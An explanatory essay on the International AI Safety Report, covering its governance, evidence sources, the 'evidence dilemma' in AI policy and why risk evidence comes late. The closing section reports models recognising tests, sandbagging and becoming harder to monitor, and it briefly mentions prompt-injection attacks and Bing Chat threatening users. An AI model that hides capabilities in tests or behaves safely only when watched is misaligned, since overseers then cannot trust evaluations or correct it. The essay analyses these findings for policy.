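# How the International AI Safety Report tracks AI risks when evidence is scarce

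## What the International AI Safety Report is and how it is made

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring scientific assessment of what the most capable AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. Governments asked for it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, has chaired it from the start. An interim report came first, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter Key Updates between them. The report is written for policymakers, who face what it calls an "evidence dilemma", in which they must either act on thin evidence or wait and risk being too late.

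The report covers general-purpose AI, which means AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This includes chatbots such as ChatGPT but excludes a program that can only play chess. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also lists image and video generators, software for controlling robots, and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited human oversight. It includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt models of that kind to other jobs, such as finding where a small molecule will bind to a protein.

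### From Bletchley Park to the second edition

The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a one-page statement issued by the summit's chair on 2 November 2023, sets out the report's mandate. The countries present had agreed to support an international and independent report on "frontier AI", the summit's term for general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of the day. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead the work and promised to provide a secretariat. The statement also set two limits that still hold: the report would summarise existing research without producing new material, and it would make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

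An interim report with contributions from 75 experts followed in May 2024, in time for the next summit, in Seoul. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) conceded that the short schedule had left many important issues unaddressed or only briefly covered. One of the improvements he wanted for the next version was more explicit judgement, in some cases, of how compelling a study is given its methods.

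The first full edition, with 96 contributing experts, came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. The writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024, and in the weeks before publication OpenAI released early test results for o3, a new model that beat every earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. In a late note at the front of *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments. He also admitted that one of the o3 results was a breakthrough he had until recently thought out of reach.

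Key Updates are short reports on a limited topic, issued between full editions because, as Bengio explained in the foreword to the first, significant changes in AI can happen within months or even weeks. The first was released on 15 October 2025, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered the advances in capabilities since January and their implications for biological risks, cyber security, the labour market and human oversight of AI systems. The second followed on 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), and covered technical safeguards and how companies and governments manage risk.

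The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026), the same month as a summit in India. It has a narrower scope than the first edition and draws on evidence published before December 2025.

Searches of the web, news and preprints up to early December 2026 found no later Key Update and no announcement of a third edition. The Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025), a web page last revised on 1 June 2026, still describes the November 2025 text as the second of two. An unannounced further edition may be in preparation.

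The report is separate from the work of a newer body, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, though the two are easy to confuse. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists 40 members, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel has since presented its own first annual report, as described in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Bengio and his co-writers describe their 2026 edition as a complement to assessments, including the UN panel's, that cover broader concerns such as human rights, fairness and privacy.

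### Who writes it, and who can change the text

A team of a little over 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Bengio oversaw two lead writers, Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria. Under them were three chapter leads and then the writers of individual sections, most of whom work at universities, research institutes and non-profit organisations. The "over 100 experts" mentioned in press releases also include senior advisers and government nominees. The advisers hold widely differing views, and include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, a well-known sceptic of such predictions.

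Drafts go through two rounds of review. Outside specialists first read early drafts on their own subjects. A consolidated draft then goes to the senior advisers, the government nominees, companies and civil society organisations. The writers consider the comments and adopt those they think appropriate.

Company involvement has grown. For the interim report, Bengio took no input from private-sector representatives, to avoid conflicts of interest (although Japan's nominee came from the Sony Group). He then invited companies to submit evidence for the full edition. By 2026 the list of industry reviewers had 18 names, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so companies now read drafts of a report that assesses their own products. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that neither industry nor government had any influence over the content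 of the first edition. That claim is fair if "influence" means the power to decide, but too strong if it includes comments that the writers accepted.

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, to which each participating country or international organisation nominates one person. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a set of principles and procedures from February 2024, gives the Chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, including its wording. The panel should meet at least twice during the preparation of each report to give feedback on drafts, and the Chair and secretariat try to bring its members to a consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides, and a member who still disagrees can have the dissent printed in a footnote or an appendix.

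A government therefore cannot veto the report or rewrite any of it, but its nominee can object in public. In the interim report, Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, recorded his concern that the tone was "excessively negative" and could suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might undermine the report's effect on policymakers. He also called the absence of human rights assessments a significant omission. The 2024 procedures applied only to the interim report and the first full edition, with a review due before any later report. But the panel's role in 2026 looks much the same, as Bengio and Clare's team state that it "provided technical feedback only".

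The nominees on the UK government's July 2025 list of the *International AI Safety Report* panel include professors, heads of research institutes and serving officials, such as the American nominee, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the US Department of Commerce. The United States then dropped out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) lists 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU as nominating panel members for the second edition, and the United States is not among them. Bengio said that the American side had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. No part of the text depends on any one government's approval, so the effect on the content was probably small. The report's loss of standing may matter more, because many of the leading AI developers are American.

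The British government is more closely involved in the report than any other, and the Crown holds the copyright. The secretariat is based at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, and at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. Its staff organise the panel, collate the members' comments, coordinate the resulting edits and advise the Chair on whom to recruit as writers. When the first edition came out, the UK had agreed with the other countries to keep providing the secretariat until they settled on a long-term international home. The 2026 edition still lists the same two hosts.

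The rule against policy recommendations dates from the Bletchley statement, and the procedures of 2024 repeat it. Neither document justifies it at length, though the statement contrasts recommending policy with helping to "inform" it. The reason is likely political, because China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and the EU could all support a common account of the evidence in 2023 but could hardly have supported a common list of laws. In practice, the writers describe what a measure does and how well it seems to work, and leave the choice to governments. The conclusion of the interim report, however, included what most readers would call advice. It described an "urgent need" to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks, and supported this with the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious possible harm can justify action before there is proof.

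### Where the evidence comes from

The writers run few studies of their own and instead assess existing research. Because the field moves quickly, the procedures allow them to cite work that has not been peer reviewed, provided the sources are of high quality and the text acknowledges their limitations. The 2026 edition comes closest to presenting new material. It includes forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies expert prediction, and scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 developed with the OECD.

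Much of the evidence on capabilities consists of benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, marked in a set way, that researchers use to compare AI models. The first Key Update cites Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of more than 2,500 expert-written questions in over 100 subjects. In August 2025 the best models answered about 26% correctly, compared with less than 5% for models from early 2024.

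An indicator is a quantity with a fixed definition and source that someone measures repeatedly because it is thought to be informative about a risk. The unemployment rate is one example. A benchmark score can become an indicator if the test stays the same, researchers keep applying it in the same way, and there is some reason to connect the score with a possible harm. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) contains a good candidate. It plots how often "prompt injection" attacks, which are inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards, succeed within ten attempts against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The definition is clear and the link to misuse is direct, but the developers reported the figures themselves.

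Throughout the series, the report depends on companies for data about their own products, and the writers mark such sources with an asterisk after the reference number. In the 2026 edition, the reference for OpenAI's GPT-5 has an asterisk, while the reference for Apertus, a model built by Swiss public institutions, does not. An unmarked source may still, however, be a company's account of its own work. In the interim report's reference list, company announcements and many company preprints have an asterisk, but the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3 does not, and neither do several other company papers that appeared at academic conferences. The conferences had reviewed these unmarked papers.

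### How the 2026 edition is laid out

Three questions organise the second edition, with a chapter for each:

1. What can general-purpose AI do today, and how might its capabilities change?
2. What emerging risks does it pose?
3. What approaches to managing those risks exist, and how effective are they?

The chapter on risks sorts them into three classes according to how the harm comes about.

| Class of risk | How the harm arises | Sections in the 2026 edition |
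|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone uses AI to do damage | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | The AI system fails, or acts in ways nobody intended | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Many people and organisations deploy highly capable AI across society and the economy | Labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy |

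The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently from the report, to mean the danger of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

Some headings recur from section to section. "Updates" covers what has changed since the previous edition. "Challenges for policymakers" sets out what makes decisions about the risk difficult, which is about as close to advice as the mandate permits. "Evidence gaps" lists what researchers do not yet know, partly to guide future work. The January 2025 edition began to highlight evidence gaps and policy challenges as part of a restructuring meant to make it more relevant to policymakers than the interim report. The gaps are often surprisingly basic. For scams, blackmail and fake intimate imagery, the 2026 edition reports that harm is well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

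## The evidence dilemma as an argument

The evidence dilemma is a choice between two possible mistakes: acting on limited evidence and acting too late. It is also an argument that relies on claims about how quickly AI changes, how slowly evidence arrives, and how well early and late measures work. People who study AI policy, including some who helped write the report, disagree about what each of these claims implies.

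### How the wording changed between editions

In January 2025, Bengio and his co-writers listed the dilemma among the report's key findings. They wrote that early measures based on limited evidence might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could leave society unprepared "or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if capabilities and their risks rose suddenly. They attributed the dilemma to how quickly and unpredictably AI advances, and gave the example of academic cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

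The February 2026 edition restates the dilemma in several places, with small variations. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can lead to "entrenching ineffective interventions", and in the introduction they add that such interventions may be "even harmful". Waiting can leave society vulnerable to potentially serious harm. These passages mention neither sudden leaps nor impossible mitigation.

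| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the problem | Fast and unpredictable advances | Fast advances, slow evidence, gaps in scientific understanding, and information that companies keep to themselves |
| Danger of acting early | Measures may be ineffective or unnecessary | Ineffective measures may become entrenched, or do harm |
| Danger of waiting | Society may be unprepared, and mitigation may be impossible | Society may be vulnerable to serious harm |
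| Help on offer | Early warning systems and risk management frameworks | A summary of what researchers know, with the gaps marked |

The new wording makes early action look more dangerous and delay less so. A government can abandon an unnecessary measure after wasting some money, but an entrenched measure stays in force even after it has clearly failed. The 2025 wording could be read as a mild case for precaution, because acting too early was wasteful while acting too late might be a permanent mistake. Under the 2026 wording, either mistake might be permanent. However, the change is one of emphasis, since the 2026 glossary still defines the dilemma with the older phrase "ineffective or unnecessary regulations".

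The dilemma has also become more central. In 2025 it was one of several findings, and the main text discussed it under the "societal challenges" of managing risk. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues say the whole work aims to help policymakers through the dilemma. They focus on emerging risks because the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited. The second edition therefore concentrates on the cases that fit the argument best. A well-documented harm such as fraud with cloned voices poses less of a dilemma, because governments already know the problem exists.

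### The premises and the objections to them

The argument has four premises:

1. The capabilities of general-purpose AI change fast.
2. Evidence about their effects comes late.
3. Early action can be useless or harmful, and hard to undo.
4. Late action can fail, or come after the damage.

If all four premises are true, policymakers run a serious risk whether they act early or wait. Concluding that they should do one or the other would take a further premise about which mistake is worse. The International AI Safety Report leaves that judgment to governments, which must choose "the appropriate level of prudence and caution".

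Hardly anyone disputes that AI capabilities change fast. By the end of 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. People disagree about whether fast-changing capabilities mean fast-changing risks. Arvind Narayanan, one of the report's senior advisers, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor think they usually do not. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for Columbia University's Knight Institute, they argue that an organisation will not trust a system with important decisions until the system has performed reliably in less critical work. A system that took its instructions too literally would fail in that earlier work, and its developers would have to redesign it.

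This is a good point about uses of AI that depend on an institution. It has much less force for a student with an essay to write or a criminal who wants malicious code, because neither needs anyone's approval. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months of its launch, which helps to explain how cheating could spread so quickly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply published under the name oliviahelens, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but it rejects their inference that AI is continuous with past technologies because its impacts arrive gradually. The premise therefore supports the dilemma best for risks that individuals can create on their own, and less well for those that depend on employers or public bodies changing how they work.

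One reply to the claim that evidence comes late is that there may be little evidence of severe harm because there is little severe harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a 2024 letter in which congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and others opposed a Californian AI bill, arguing that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. The paper counters with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times without disaster before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. The earlier successes had led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

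A clean record can mislead. A spacecraft with a one in ten chance of disaster on each flight still has about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of completing nine safe flights in a row. But the sceptics are right that a lack of observed harm is sometimes evidence of safety. If a harm would be frequent and easy to see, and nobody has seen it after years of heavy use, it is probably rare. The premise is strongest for harms that are severe and infrequent, or that would arise only from systems more capable than those in use.

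Some early government rules on AI may become outdated because they apply to a model only if training it took more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers a question, and Bengio and colleagues note that this may make the thresholds less effective. Opponents of early rules can also point to older cases. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for very powerful AI, acknowledges that calls to regulate speculative AI risks resemble past calls to regulate, or over-regulate, nuclear energy.

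This premise is too broad, because "early action" covers very different things. Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule. They think the opposite about process rules, because registration and reporting help to supply the missing understanding and impose little burden if they turn out to be unnecessary. A reporting rule can still go out of date, particularly if it uses a threshold of computing power to decide who must report, but the result would usually be some pointless paperwork or a few missed companies, and a legislature can correct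 either. The premise holds for bans and for detailed requirements on how to build a system, but it is weak for most duties to disclose.

Open-weight models are the clearest reason for concern about acting too late. Their developers publish the numbers that determine how the models behave, so anyone can download and run them, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Major legislation also takes years to draft and negotiate, while the best systems improve significantly from month to month.

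Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to rely on resilience, society's capacity to take a shock and limit the damage. They draw on the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who described two approaches to new technology that work in advance, risk analysis and precaution, and two that work afterwards, liability and resilience. All four think the advance approaches suit AI poorly because it is so hard to establish the risks before people use a system. Yet a society must build resilience before a shock arrives, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own version consists of acting before harm occurs to limit it when it does. Their objection is therefore a reason to prefer some early measures to others, and it does not refute the premise that late action may fail. The evidence for resilience is also limited, since Bengio and colleagues found that many measures to build it against AI are at an early stage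 or lack systematic evaluation.

### Older forms of the problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a very similar problem, which he called the dilemma of control, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still change it easily but does not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is so much a part of the economy that control is expensive and slow. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Road-builders soon dealt with the dust, but the larger effects of the car became clear only when there were far more cars and people had come to depend on them.

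In Collingridge's account, the technology becomes entrenched, whereas the 2026 edition warns about entrenched policy. Both can happen at once, but the first risk is a reason to act early and the second is a reason to wait. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended decisions whose mistakes can be quickly detected and easily reversed. For AI, this would favour releasing a model in stages over publishing its weights, and a law with an expiry date over a permanent one.

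The precautionary principle is firmer. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment in 1992. Under this version, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. The rule is modest because it removes one excuse for delay but still lets a government refuse a measure that costs too much. A stronger version, from a meeting of scientists, lawyers and campaigners at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. Critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein object that a strong principle forbids every option, because regulation also creates risks.

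The 2024 interim report appealed to precaution in its conclusion. The evidence dilemma is closer to Sunstein's position because it covers the possible damage from regulation as well as the damage from AI.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher put a value on waiting in "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974). They considered whether to develop a piece of wild land now or postpone the decision. Nobody yet knows how much future generations will value the land, but the owner will know more later. Preserving the land now keeps both choices open, whereas the new knowledge comes too late to use if the land has already been developed. Arrow and Fisher showed that losing this flexibility counts against developing early, even for an owner who cares only about the average outcome and not about risk. A comparison of expected benefits that ignores this loss can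 therefore favour development when preservation is the better choice. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of preservation "quasi-option value", a term later economists adopted.

This supports keeping open whichever option is harder to recover, though people sometimes take it as an argument for delaying regulation. There is value in waiting to pass a law that would be difficult to repeal, and also in waiting to publish a powerful model's weights. *Radical Optionality* applies a similar idea to government itself. It argues that governments should build the institutional capacity to respond to a broad range of outcomes, because there is a real possibility of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years and profound uncertainty about what such systems will be able to do.

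### How much evidence should a government need?

This question became political in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill directed at catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. Lofgren had opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". That same year, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that "highly committal policy" should be a response to risks that meet a high standard of evidence. The paper set out four milestones. In the first three, researchers would classify the ways AI could cause harm, study how much risk it adds beyond existing technology, and classify the possible policies. The fourth was a blueprint matching policies to different conditions in society.

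Casper and colleagues found these milestones easy to agree with but too vague to use. They pointed out that a public database of AI risks arguably met the first one already. Their main objection is that existing evidence is skewed, so a government that relies on it will systematically neglect some risks. Some evidence is never made public. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Some effects are also hard to measure, and the available tests can be poor substitutes. One study found that many benchmarks for harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability. Companies also produce a large share of the research, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023.

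Who presents the evidence to a regulator also matters. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on US federal AI policy, distinguishes "issue advocates", who cite evidence that narrows the choice of policies, from "honest brokers", who cite evidence that widens it.

Casper and colleagues then point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which spent decades insisting that the science was too uncertain to justify regulation. S. J. Green, who had been head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison shows that an industry can abuse a call for more evidence, but not that any particular call is an abuse. An important difference is that tobacco was already killing people when its makers questioned the science, whereas some of the AI harms at issue have not occurred and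 may never occur.

Casper and his co-authors also criticise the 2024 article for not listing company affiliations held by five of its 17 authors, including a senior post at Meta. An updated version acknowledged the unlisted affiliations but did not name them. Readers should have been told about them, but they do not determine whether the article is right.

Their paper also lists 15 measures that would produce evidence without presupposing which risks are real. Governments could set up institutes to study AI, require developers to register their most advanced models, commission independent risk assessments, protect whistleblowers and make companies report serious incidents. By the paper's count, the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place in February 2025, while Britain and the United States each had only a national AI institute. Most of the measures require record-keeping, whereas lawyers commonly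 advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could later use in court. If every developer has to document its risks, and courts can compare developers' records, a company is no longer legally safer for not knowing about its risks.

The paper responds to two objections. The first is that the measures would be burdensome, and the paper replies that major developers have already promised to do the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. The second is that disclosure would lead to stricter laws, and the paper replies that it would do so only by persuading legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. The second reply is better, because the first relies on the largest companies, and smaller developers may find the same paperwork much harder.

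By the middle of 2025 the two sides had moved closer together. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto and Bommasani helped write, quotes the evidence dilemma and concludes that carefully tailored policy can speed up scientific understanding. Several of Bommasani's co-authors from 2024 have also supported stronger disclosure rules and legal protection for independent researchers. California then passed SB 53, which requires developers of advanced models to share some information about risks. The two sides still disagree about how strong the evidence must be before a government restricts what companies can build or release.

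Narayanan and Kapoor are the most demanding on that question. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they see predictions of AI catastrophe as such beliefs. They particularly oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licences or a ban on open-weight models. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, these policies would concentrate the market and create single points of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies to be robust, which means they should do good, or at least no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are false. They therefore support transparency, incident reporting and early warning systems, which would help whichever view of AI is correct.

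Critics in 2026 have accepted more of this than might be expected. One writer agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's economic effects so far look normal, but thought that cyber and biological risks justified "extraordinary" intervention, including limits on what companies can release. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May, in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They proposed resilience measures that need no such powers, but admitted that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in them. That reluctance is a serious weakness in their position, because resilience measures protect nobody if governments do not pay for them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* allows that their policy conclusions may be correct, but for the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is not normal, a country would put itself in danger by slowing its defences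 while its adversaries advance.

These disagreements exist within the report's own team. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor are all in the writing group for both editions. That may be one reason the report presents the dilemma as a problem for policymakers to weigh, without giving a verdict.

### Two ways out

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report described two kinds of arrangement that "may reduce this dilemma". One brings in specific protective measures when new evidence of a risk appears. The other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a new model.

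Arrangements of the first kind are usually if-then commitments. A company or government names a capability that would be dangerous, chooses tests that would reveal it, and decides in advance what to do if a model reaches the threshold. Under Meta's framework in 2025, for example, the company would not release a model it rated as "high" risk and would stop developing one it rated as "critical". Such commitments are attractive because people who disagree about when a danger will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what to do if it does, and those who expect no danger should expect the promise to restrict them little.

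If a test misses a dangerous capability, it triggers no safeguards, and the developer releases the model as if it were safe. The International AI Safety Report says models have become better at telling a test from real use, so such failures have become more likely. Companies also set their own thresholds, and these commitments are mostly voluntary. There is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases the model.

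Requiring proof of safety instead puts the burden on the developer, who has to make a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The developer can't release the system until it has that evidence. Other industries have long worked this way. The Federal Aviation Administration approves a new type of aeroplane before it flies, as Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has pointed out in a discussion of AI rules. Some nuclear regulators make operators estimate the probability of certain accidents and show that it is below a fixed limit.

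AI developers cannot yet meet the nuclear standard, because they do not understand their models well enough to guarantee that a model will never behave in a given way. A regulator that insisted on this standard would in effect ban new models, while one that accepted whatever developers could offer might reduce the safety case to a formality. A workable rule would have to fall somewhere in between, and deciding where would revive much of the original disagreement about how much evidence is enough.

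The two approaches have begun to merge. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out a dangerous level of biological capability, even though their tests had not shown one. A commitment to add safeguards when danger cannot be ruled out gives some protection against weak tests, but also causes more false alarms.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose a harm from AI has probability *p* of occurring and would cost society 100 if nobody did anything. A protective measure costs 10 and prevents 80% of the harm if the government introduces it early, or 20% if late. If the government waits, it learns for certain whether the harm is coming.

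A government that acts now loses 10 whether or not the harm comes. If it comes, society also suffers the 20 that the measure fails to prevent, so the expected loss is 10 + 20*p*. A government that waits loses nothing unless the harm comes, in which case it loses 10 on the late measure and society suffers the remaining 80, so the expected loss is 90*p*. Acting now has the lower expected loss when 10 + 20*p* is less than 90*p*, which is when *p* is above one in seven, or about 14%. On these numbers, acting now can make sense even if the harm will probably never happen.

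The result depends heavily on how well late action works. If late action prevents 70% of the harm, the expected loss from waiting is only 40*p* and the break-even probability rises to 50%. If a lack of evidence leads the government to choose an early measure that prevents 40% of the harm, where a good one would have prevented 80%, the expected loss from acting now is 10 + 60*p*, and acting now is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is above 33%. If the measure becomes entrenched, so that the government cannot repeal it, and it causes a further loss of 10 whenever the harm does not occur, the break-even probability is 25%.

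Now suppose there is a leading signal, such as a test result that tends to come before the harm, and it catches half of the cases in time for early action. In those cases the cost is 30, with 10 for the measure and 20 for the remaining harm. In the other half it is still 90. Waiting therefore costs 60*p* on average, and acting at once is better only if *p* is above 25%. If the signal also gives a false alarm in 10% of the cases where no harm is coming, the government sometimes spends 10 on an unnecessary measure. This adds 1 − *p* to the average cost of waiting and lowers the break-even slightly, to 23%.

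| If the government waits | Expected cost of waiting | Acting now is better when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Late action prevents 20% of the harm | 90*p* | 14% |
| Late action prevents 70% of the harm | 40*p* | 50% |
| Late action prevents 20%, and a signal catches half the cases in time | 60*p* | 25% |
| The same, with a 10% false-alarm rate | 1 + 59*p* | 23% |

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody knows *p*. A sound estimate needs either a record of similar past events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker, and they say AI risk has neither. Forecasters' personal estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. This is a good reason not to base a policy on a single number. But in the example, a government only has to judge whether *p* is above or below the break-even value, and a reader who has no idea what *p* is can still see what would make waiting safer.

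The argument also assumes that waiting will reveal the truth, which holds much better for some risks than for others. Astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty years before that date. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation now would not reveal whether a war will break out in the next decade. They put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, with disastrous results, in the same class as the asteroid. Even if they are right, waiting helps only if the answer comes in time to act on it.

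The example also lets us calculate the signal's value if we ignore false alarms. When *p* is 10%, the best plan without the signal is to wait, at an expected cost of 9. Waiting with the signal has an expected cost of 6, so the signal is worth 3. At 20%, the best plan without the signal is to act now, at an expected cost of 14. Waiting with the signal has an expected cost of 12, so the signal is worth 2. At 30%, the signal is worth nothing because the government should act now whether it has the signal or not. The signal is most valuable, at about 4.3, when *p* is 14%, because acting now and waiting without the signal then have nearly the same expected cost.

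A leading signal is worth much less when late action works well. If late action prevents 70% of the harm and *p* is 10%, the signal saves only 0.5. Research on leading signals should therefore concentrate on risks for which a late response would fail, such as the misuse of a model that nobody can withdraw.

False alarms matter most when the harm is unlikely. If *p* is 10%, an alarm from the signal with the 10% false-alarm rate raises the probability of harm to about 36%, well above the 14% that justifies action. If *p* is only 2%, the same alarm raises it to about 9%, so the government would do better to ignore it.

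A signal is also useful only if somebody can respond in time. Suppose the signal still appears early in half of the cases, but the government is so slow to agree on a measure that it acts in time in only half of those. The signal now helps in a quarter of all cases, and the break-even drops from 25% to 18%. If the government agreed on the measure and its threshold in advance, the break-even would return to 25% without any improvement in the science.

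## Why evidence about AI risks comes late

A warning sign helps only if it appears before the harm, but much of the evidence about general-purpose AI appears later than governments would like. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues attribute this delay mainly to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that developers don't share. They say commercial competition and slow-moving institutions add to the problem.

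### Tests that fail to predict real use

Much of the early evidence about a new model comes from tests before its release, and a score can mislead in several ways. One is contamination, which occurs when a test's questions and answers are in the model's training data, so the model can repeat an answer it could not have worked out. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in some field on its own, but 20 of the 100 questions on a test have leaked into its training data. If it gets all 20 right and 60% of the rest, it scores 68%. Outsiders cannot correct for the extra eight points unless they know what was in the training data, and companies rarely give those details.

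A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. A model that fails 1% of the time makes a third as many mistakes as one that fails 3% of the time, but on a 100-question test, the difference between scores of 99 and 97 could easily be luck. Researchers then have to write a harder test, which has no past results, so nobody can directly compare its scores with those from the old test.

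A new and difficult test may still measure the wrong thing. Models can sometimes use shortcuts to pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question, which inflates their scores. More generally, there is an evaluation gap between how a system performs in tests before release and how it behaves in real use. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a study of language models that researchers had further trained to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, agreeing with users' false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. But they scored about the same on benchmarks as the more reliable models, so a company that looked only at benchmarks would have had no reason not to release them.

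Bengio and colleagues infer from one study that some harms surface only after release. The study supports a narrower conclusion, because the researchers found the errors in an experiment that a developer could run before releasing a model. Their other example, from a medical setting, is better evidence for the broad claim. Models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions, and test writers can't foresee everything people will ask on that scale.

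Automatic marking is another source of error. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave an AI agent a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. The tasks came from a larger trial in which human developers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

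Both results are about the AI of early 2025, and METR has struggled to update the trial. Developers who expect AI to save them hours on a task are reluctant to submit it to an experiment that may make them do it without AI. In a later round, METR (2026) concluded that it was systematically missing the tasks where developers expected AI to help most, so its new estimate was probably a lower bound. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off. But METR expects the bias to grow as AI improves, so this way of measuring AI's effect becomes less reliable as the effect grows.

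### Models that recognise tests

A safety test is informative only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Models are getting better at recognising tests, which weakens the evidence. If a model may have recognised the test, a good score does not show whether it is safe or behaves safely only in tests. Bengio and colleagues add that in some experiments, models have done worse in tests than they could, which researchers call "sandbagging".

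Developers and governments can do more to oversee a model than audit it before release. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (UK AI Security Institute (AISI), May 2026), based partly on 25 interviews with experts, lists two other parts of oversight: monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. These matter more as audits become less informative, but monitoring is getting harder too. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind that report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

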